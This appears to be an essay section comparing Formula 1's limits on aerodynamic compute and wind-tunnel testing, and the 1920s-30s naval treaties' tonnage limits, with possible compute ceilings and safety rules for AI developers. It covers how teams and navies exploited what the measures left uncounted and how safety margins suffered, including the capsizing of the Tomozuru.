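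Electricity regulators had a simple measure of reliability, the number of minutes without power. There is no such measure for whether a model's goals are safe, but some parts of a developer's safety work are nearly as easy to count. OpenAI expects staff to pause an agent's activity if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. A regulator could check for missed deadlines like this and fine the developer for each one, so that cutting the monitoring team would no longer save money.

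## What did designers do under hard limits in Formula 1 and in naval treaties?

Formula 1 is one of the few industries with a ceiling on research compute. The sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), limits how much computing each team may use to simulate airflow over its car, a method called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). It also limits how much teams may test scale models in wind tunnels. Airflow largely determines how fast a car can take a corner, so without limits the richest teams would buy as much of both kinds of testing as they could.

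### From a teams' agreement to a compute meter

Formula 1 teams set the first limits themselves. In January 2009 they signed an agreement restricting aerodynamic tests, according to *FOTA Heathrow meeting notes* (2009), a statement by their association. Autosport reported that a team could exchange wind-tunnel time for simulation at a fixed ratio, up to an overall limit. Later that year the teams promised to return spending to early-1990s levels, a promise that Motor Sport's *Concorde deal is finally signed* called the "politically correct version of a cost cap". The FIA unofficially put early-1990s spending at about £50 million a year.

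In 2014 the FIA put the exchange into its own rules:

wind-tunnel hours per week ≤ H × (1 − average simulation ÷ T)

H was 30 hours and T was 30 teraflops (30 trillion operations per second), averaged over eight weeks. A team that averaged 20 teraflops could run its tunnel for 10 hours a week. Because the rule used an average, a team could also run a 60-teraflop computer half the time. These amounts are tiny by AI standards. A single H100 can do about 34 teraflops at the high precision these rules counted, so one running continuously would have exceeded the whole allowance.

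For 2021 the FIA separated the two limits and set both higher for less successful teams. The figures in the table come from Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014* and the FIA's *2017 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2017) and *2026 Formula 1* (2026).

| Rules | Wind tunnel | Simulation | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams' agreement, before 2014 | 60 hours | 40 teraflops | Exchangeable |
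| 2014 | 30 hours a week | 30 teraflops | Exchangeable |
| 2017 | 25 hours a week | 25 teraflops | Exchangeable |
| 2026 | 80 hours per period of about eight weeks | 6 million allocation-unit hours and 2,000 new car shapes per period | Separate |

The 2026 figures are for the team in seventh place. The champions get 70% of them and the team in tenth gets 115%, which is 64% more than the champions. The gap was smaller in 2021, when the scale ran from 90% to 112.5%, according to ITPro. A similar scale for AI developers would slow the leader most, but it would also help the others catch up, which might make the leader less willing to spend time on safety.

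The FIA sometimes bans research outright for a time. It prohibited aerodynamic work on the redesigned 2026 cars until 2025 so that no team could get an early start (Maher, *FIA outlaws critical aerodynamic F1 testing until 2025 season*).

### Choosing chips to suit the count

Until 2021 the compute limit depended on what a chip could do in theory. The 2017 rules used this formula:

teraflops = (operations per cycle × clock speed × cores × seconds) ÷ (seconds in eight weeks × 1,000)

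Clock speed is measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles per second, and a core is one of a chip's separate processors. If a team ran 1,000 cores at 3 GHz for half of the eight weeks, and each core could do four operations per cycle, its count would be 6 teraflops. If each core could do eight operations per cycle, the count would be 12 teraflops, even if the simulation didn't use the extra capacity.

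Formula 1's computing limit counted a chip's theoretical speed, which fluid simulations often couldn't reach because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Teams therefore wanted chips with a lower theoretical speed that ran the simulations almost as fast. The FIA let them count some Intel chips at four operations per cycle instead of eight if they could prove that they had not used AVX, a feature that performs several calculations at once. A team that gave up AVX could run twice as many cores for the same count.

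Around 2012 the chip maker AMD went further and built a custom processor, nicknamed "Fangio", with deliberately limited arithmetic. Saw (2022), in *Mercedes and AMD share how working together helped them win*, writes that AMD made it for Ferrari and limited each core to two operations per cycle, which allowed up to four times as much simulation as rivals could do. The formula gives a factor of four over chips counted at eight operations per cycle, assuming Ferrari's cores were no slower in practice. AMD's account confirms that the chip existed but doesn't mention Ferrari or the size of the gain.

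Even a small difference between theoretical and real speed was valuable. Writing in High Power Media's *CFD* before the 2014 rules, Rob Lewis imagined a chip that loses 25% of its theoretical speed but only 5% of its real speed on simulations. A team could fit a third more of these chips under the limit and get about 27% more work done. Lewis complained that teams were throwing away perfectly good computers to buy such chips, which raised their costs under a rule meant to save money.

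Other ways of improving speed didn't count toward the limit. Rescale's *Why Formula One CFD Simulations Should Go with a Unified Cloud HPC* points out that the rules restricted processors but not software, and that rich teams could buy faster connections between machines. Rescale sells cloud computing and wanted teams to use it, but the 2017 formula supports its point. The FIA counted the time processors spent exchanging data, so a team with faster connections could finish a simulation in fewer counted seconds. Preparing a simulation and analysing its results didn't count either.

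The 2026 rules no longer count operations:

allocation-unit hours = cores × clock speed × seconds ÷ 3,600

At 3 GHz, the full allowance is enough to run about 1,500 cores continuously for eight weeks. Reducing the amount of arithmetic a chip can do no longer lowers the count, but a chip that does more per cycle is now more valuable. The FIA also requires that any type of chip a team uses be available to all the others, which rules out another chip like Fangio. Teams can't declare a clock speed below the manufacturer's standard one. They must currently run these simulations on CPUs, but the FIA plans to allow GPUs from 2028.

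The limit on new car shapes closes another gap, because a team with only a compute limit could run thousands of crude simulations. The compute limit is still needed, since a team could otherwise use an enormous amount of computing on each shape. Machine learning is harder to control. The 2026 rules treat AI trained on simulation results as part of restricted simulation, but the compute limit covers only the stage that solves the flow equations. The computing used to train such a model therefore seems to fall outside the limit.

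Enforcement relies on records and inspections. Teams report their use within 14 days of the end of each period and must normally keep the detailed shapes they simulated for two years. A team that exceeds the limit loses at least ten times the excess from its later allowances. For example, a team that makes 325 wind-tunnel runs when the limit is 320 gets 270 in the next period.

### Did the limit make simulation less useful?

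Lewis's larger complaint was that the limit had created a "less useful" branch of the science. Carmakers were beginning to use unsteady simulations, which track how the airflow changes over time, while Formula 1 teams mostly used steady-state ones, which calculate an average flow and need far less computing. Teams also avoided automatic optimisation, in which a computer tries many variations of a part, and went back to having engineers draw each one.

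Sam Wakelam made a similar argument about heat in High Power Media's *Regulations and CFD development part 2*. A carmaker had developed a way to represent a whole lap with about 20 steady-state simulations, but Wakelam estimated that analysing one version of a Formula 1 car this way would use most of a team's allowance. Simulating brake temperatures along with the air flow also took too much computing to be attractive. Teams were redesigning the brake cooling ducts to improve aerodynamics, and he thought they might overlook the cooling.

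Neither writer measured how much useful research the limit prevented. Some of what teams learned about efficient simulation probably helped other engineers, just as DeepSeek's techniques were useful to developers with plenty of chips. The FIA also left teams some room to improve their methods by letting them simulate cars more than 30 months old without using their allowance.

The 2022 season gives the complaint some support. New rules that year produced cars that bounced violently at high speed, a problem called porpoising, and most teams discovered it only when they began driving them. A steady-state simulation can't show a car bouncing. Wind-tunnel tests are limited in a similar way, because even the 2026 rules forbid raising or lowering a model faster than the equivalent of 33 millimetres a second on a real car. But unsteady simulations of a whole moving car took a great deal of compute,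 and nobody knows whether teams with unlimited compute would have run the right ones.

### Mercedes changes its processors

Mercedes replaced its simulation computers with ones using AMD's EPYC processors at the start of 2020. An upcoming spending cap would include the cost of computers. The team also had limited space for the new machines and expected to use them for three years. Simon Williams, its head of aerodynamic software, said the team tested processors from several makers on its own simulations and chose the ones that did the most work per clock cycle.

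In promotional material about a team it sponsors, AMD says the new system was 20% more efficient than the old one. The old computers were three and a half years old, so a rival's new chips might have brought much of the same gain. AMD's page also quotes Williams as saying that 20% faster computing helped to cut "the time in half". A computer that is 20% faster saves only about 17% of the time. The rest of the saving may come from when simulations finish. If one finishes during the working day, engineers can start another overnight and have two results by the next morning instead of one.

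Williams called the processors essential to winning championships. Mercedes won the teams' title in 2020 and 2021, but it had also won the previous six, so those wins are weak evidence that the processors helped.

### The spending cap

In 2021 the FIA also capped each team's annual spending at $145 million, a limit that fell to $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023, with adjustments for inflation and the number of races. The cap excluded marketing, the pay of drivers and of the three other highest-paid employees, and the cost of engines, which later got a separate cap. In 2026 the FIA raised the teams' cap to $215 million, partly because the new cap covers more kinds of spending.

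Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices* reported in 2022 that Formula 1 teams were introducing fewer upgrades and planning them more carefully, instead of fitting every improvement as soon as they found it. A manager at Dell, which supplies McLaren, said in BlackBook Motorsport's *McLaren F1 team and Dell develop CFD wind tunnel* that a team that might once have bought a new computer system every year now had to make it last for two.

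Teams also moved some engineers to projects outside the cap, such as racing yachts and expensive road cars. This kept skilled people employed, but it raised the suspicion that these engineers were doing Formula 1 research on another budget. In 2023 the FIA tightened its rules on the use of knowledge from such projects. An AI company under a spending cap could similarly move staff to a subsidiary or a partner.

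Red Bull was the first team to break the cap. In October 2022 the FIA announced that the team had exceeded its 2021 limit by £1.86 million, or 1.6%, after wrongly leaving out costs such as catering and some social-security contributions. The FIA accepted that the excess would have been about £430,000 if Red Bull had handled a tax credit correctly. It fined the team $7 million and cut its aerodynamic testing by 10% for a year. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 and nine of 24 in 2024. A cut in testing mostly affects later cars.

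Competition at the front was closer in 2024, when four teams each won at least four races. Red Bull's dominance a year earlier shows that a cap doesn't quickly produce close racing. New car designs also arrived in 2022, so it is hard to attribute the closer racing to the cap. Rich teams also entered the capped era with wind tunnels and computers they had bought when spending was unlimited.

### Does safety get any relief?

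The main exclusions from Formula 1's spending cap do not include a general exemption for safety work. Teams pay for stronger parts and crash repairs from the same budget as upgrades. Red Bull estimated that a single crash in 2021 cost it about $1.8 million.

The testing limits have narrow exemptions for work that is easy to separate from research on performance. Under the 2026 rules, wind-tunnel work solely on brakes, wheels or tyres doesn't count towards the limits, provided that it reveals nothing about the car's bodywork. The FIA may also grant an engine maker extra testing hours for a serious, demonstrated safety or reliability problem with another team's parts.

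The FIA protects drivers mainly through compulsory standards. A car can't race until its structure has passed crash tests, so a team can't save money or weight by skipping them. Teams were much less careful where there was no such standard. In 2022 they could reduce porpoising, a bouncing at high speed, by raising their cars, but this made the cars slower, so many teams kept them low while drivers complained of back pain. The FIA then set a limit on the bouncing.

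### Cruisers built to the limit

Naval designers faced the same choice between performance and safety, but no outside body set the safety standard. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race to build battleships. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore over 16 inches. The treaty also capped each navy's total battleship tonnage, at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers.

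The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the race to build battleships. The three largest navies started none from 1923 to 1936. They began to compete in cruisers instead, and the treaty's size limit for cruisers became their standard size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then limited the total tonnage of British, American and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

The treaties limited a ship's *standard displacement*, its weight with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or spare boiler water. Fuel therefore used up none of the limit, while every ton of armour left less weight for guns and engines. France's first treaty cruisers were fast and well armed but had almost no armour. American designers were so careful with weight that their first two treaty cruisers came out about 900 tons under the limit, and they could have used that weight for protection.

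Designers found many ways to save weight. They welded steel plates instead of riveting them, because riveted plates have to overlap. They used stronger steel in thinner sheets, and aluminium for fittings. The Japanese designer Yuzuru Hiraga made a ship's armour part of the hull's structure, so that the same steel provided both protection and strength. Even so, his cruiser *Furutaka* came out about a tenth heavier than planned.

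Some governments declared false weights. Italy said that its Zara-class cruisers met the 10,000-ton limit when they displaced more than 11,000. In 1936 one of them, the *Gorizia*, needed repairs at the British base in Gibraltar, where dockyard staff could see that it was too heavy. Several Japanese cruisers were also well over the limit, partly because they had gained weight during construction. The treaties did not provide for inspections, so navies relied on each other's figures.

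The London treaty allowed Japan only 12 cruisers with 8-inch guns, so Japan built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, in mountings that it could later exchange for larger ones. It swapped them in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired. Japanese designers had also begun work on the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, while the limits still applied. At about 64,000 tons, it was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. Designers could prepare under the limits for what they would build afterward, which is the naval version of the overhang that worries critics of AI ceilings.

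### The *Tomozuru* and the Fourth Fleet

The London treaty allowed Japan fewer destroyers than its navy wanted, but it didn't count surface warships of 600 tons or less. The navy therefore ordered a class of torpedo boats with a planned displacement of 535 tons. It wanted each to carry three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, roughly half the armament of a destroyer almost three times as heavy.

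Guns and torpedo tubes sit high on a ship, which makes it easier to tip over. For small angles, the force turning a leaning ship upright is:

righting moment = weight × GM × sin(angle)

GM is the distance from a ship's centre of gravity up to its metacentre, a point whose position depends on the shape of the hull. If designers add 20 tons of weapons to a 600-ton boat, five metres above its centre of gravity, the centre of gravity rises by 20 × 5 ÷ 620 metres, or about 16 centimetres. GM may be well under a metre on a small warship, so a few such additions can remove much of the ship's stability.

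The navy had some warning in 1933, when the *Hatsuharu*, a new destroyer that was also heavily armed for its size, leaned alarmingly in turns during trials and the builders had to widen its hull. On 12 March 1934, the torpedo boat *Tomozuru*, less than three weeks after entering service, capsized in a storm while returning from a night exercise near the port of Sasebo. Only 13 of the 113 men on board survived.

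Investigators concluded that the boat carried too much weight too high up. The navy suspended its chief designer, Kikuo Fujimoto, and called Hiraga back as an adviser. It rebuilt the *Tomozuru* and the other boats of its class with lighter guns, half as many torpedo tubes, a lower bridge and added ballast. These changes reduced their top speed from about 30 knots to 28. The navy also checked the stability of the rest of the fleet and altered many ships. The *Hatsuharu* and its sister ships lost a third of their torpedo tubes and several knots of speed.

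Hull strength was also a problem. On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet, a force assembled for exercises, sailed into a typhoon off northern Japan. Waves tore the bows off two destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and the *Yugiri*, and damaged many other ships. Fifty-four men died. The designers had calculated hull strength for waves a twentieth as high as they were long, but some waves that day were about twice as steep. Investigators also suspected the welding.

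The navy strengthened its ships again and restricted welding in the most important parts of the hull. Destroyers of the same type as the two that had broken went from about 1,700 tons to more than 2,000 and lost about four knots of speed. Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaties at the end of 1936, which made the extra weight much easier to accept. If the treaty limits had lasted, the navy would have had to give up weapons, build fewer ships or cheat.

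The treaties explain the *Tomozuru* much better than they explain the broken destroyers. The Japanese navy designed the torpedo boats to fit under the 600-ton exemption. It designed the two destroyers before 1930, at a time when no treaty limited a destroyer's weight. Their light hulls reflected the navy's wish for ships more powerful than foreign ones, to make up for having fewer battleships. Britain and the United States built under the same treaties without comparable disasters. As with Mars '98, the danger came from combining a limit on size with demands that the design couldn't safely meet.

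### What the measures left out

In both fields, designers put their effort into whatever the measure didn't count. Racing teams bought faster connections and chips with less arithmetic capacity, while navies carried more fuel, fitted larger numbers of smaller guns and built ships just under 600 tons. AI developers under a ceiling would have similar opportunities. A limit in H100-equivalents based on rated speed would reward a chip with a modest rating and very fast memory, much as the 2012 rules rewarded the Fangio chip.

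The FIA has dealt with this better than the naval powers did because it can inspect the teams and rewrite its rules every year. The Washington treaty's signatories needed eight years and a new conference to limit the number of cruisers. An international AI treaty would probably resemble the naval case, while a national regulator could work more like the FIA.

In both fields, safety margins were at risk when they counted against the same limit as performance. Lowering a ship's centre of gravity meant fitting fewer guns, and stopping a car from bouncing made it slower. Formula 1 cars kept their crash protection because every car had to pass the same tests before it could race, and a team gained nothing by arguing that its budget was tight. By contrast, the Japanese navy judged the stability of its own ships while also asking for more guns on them.
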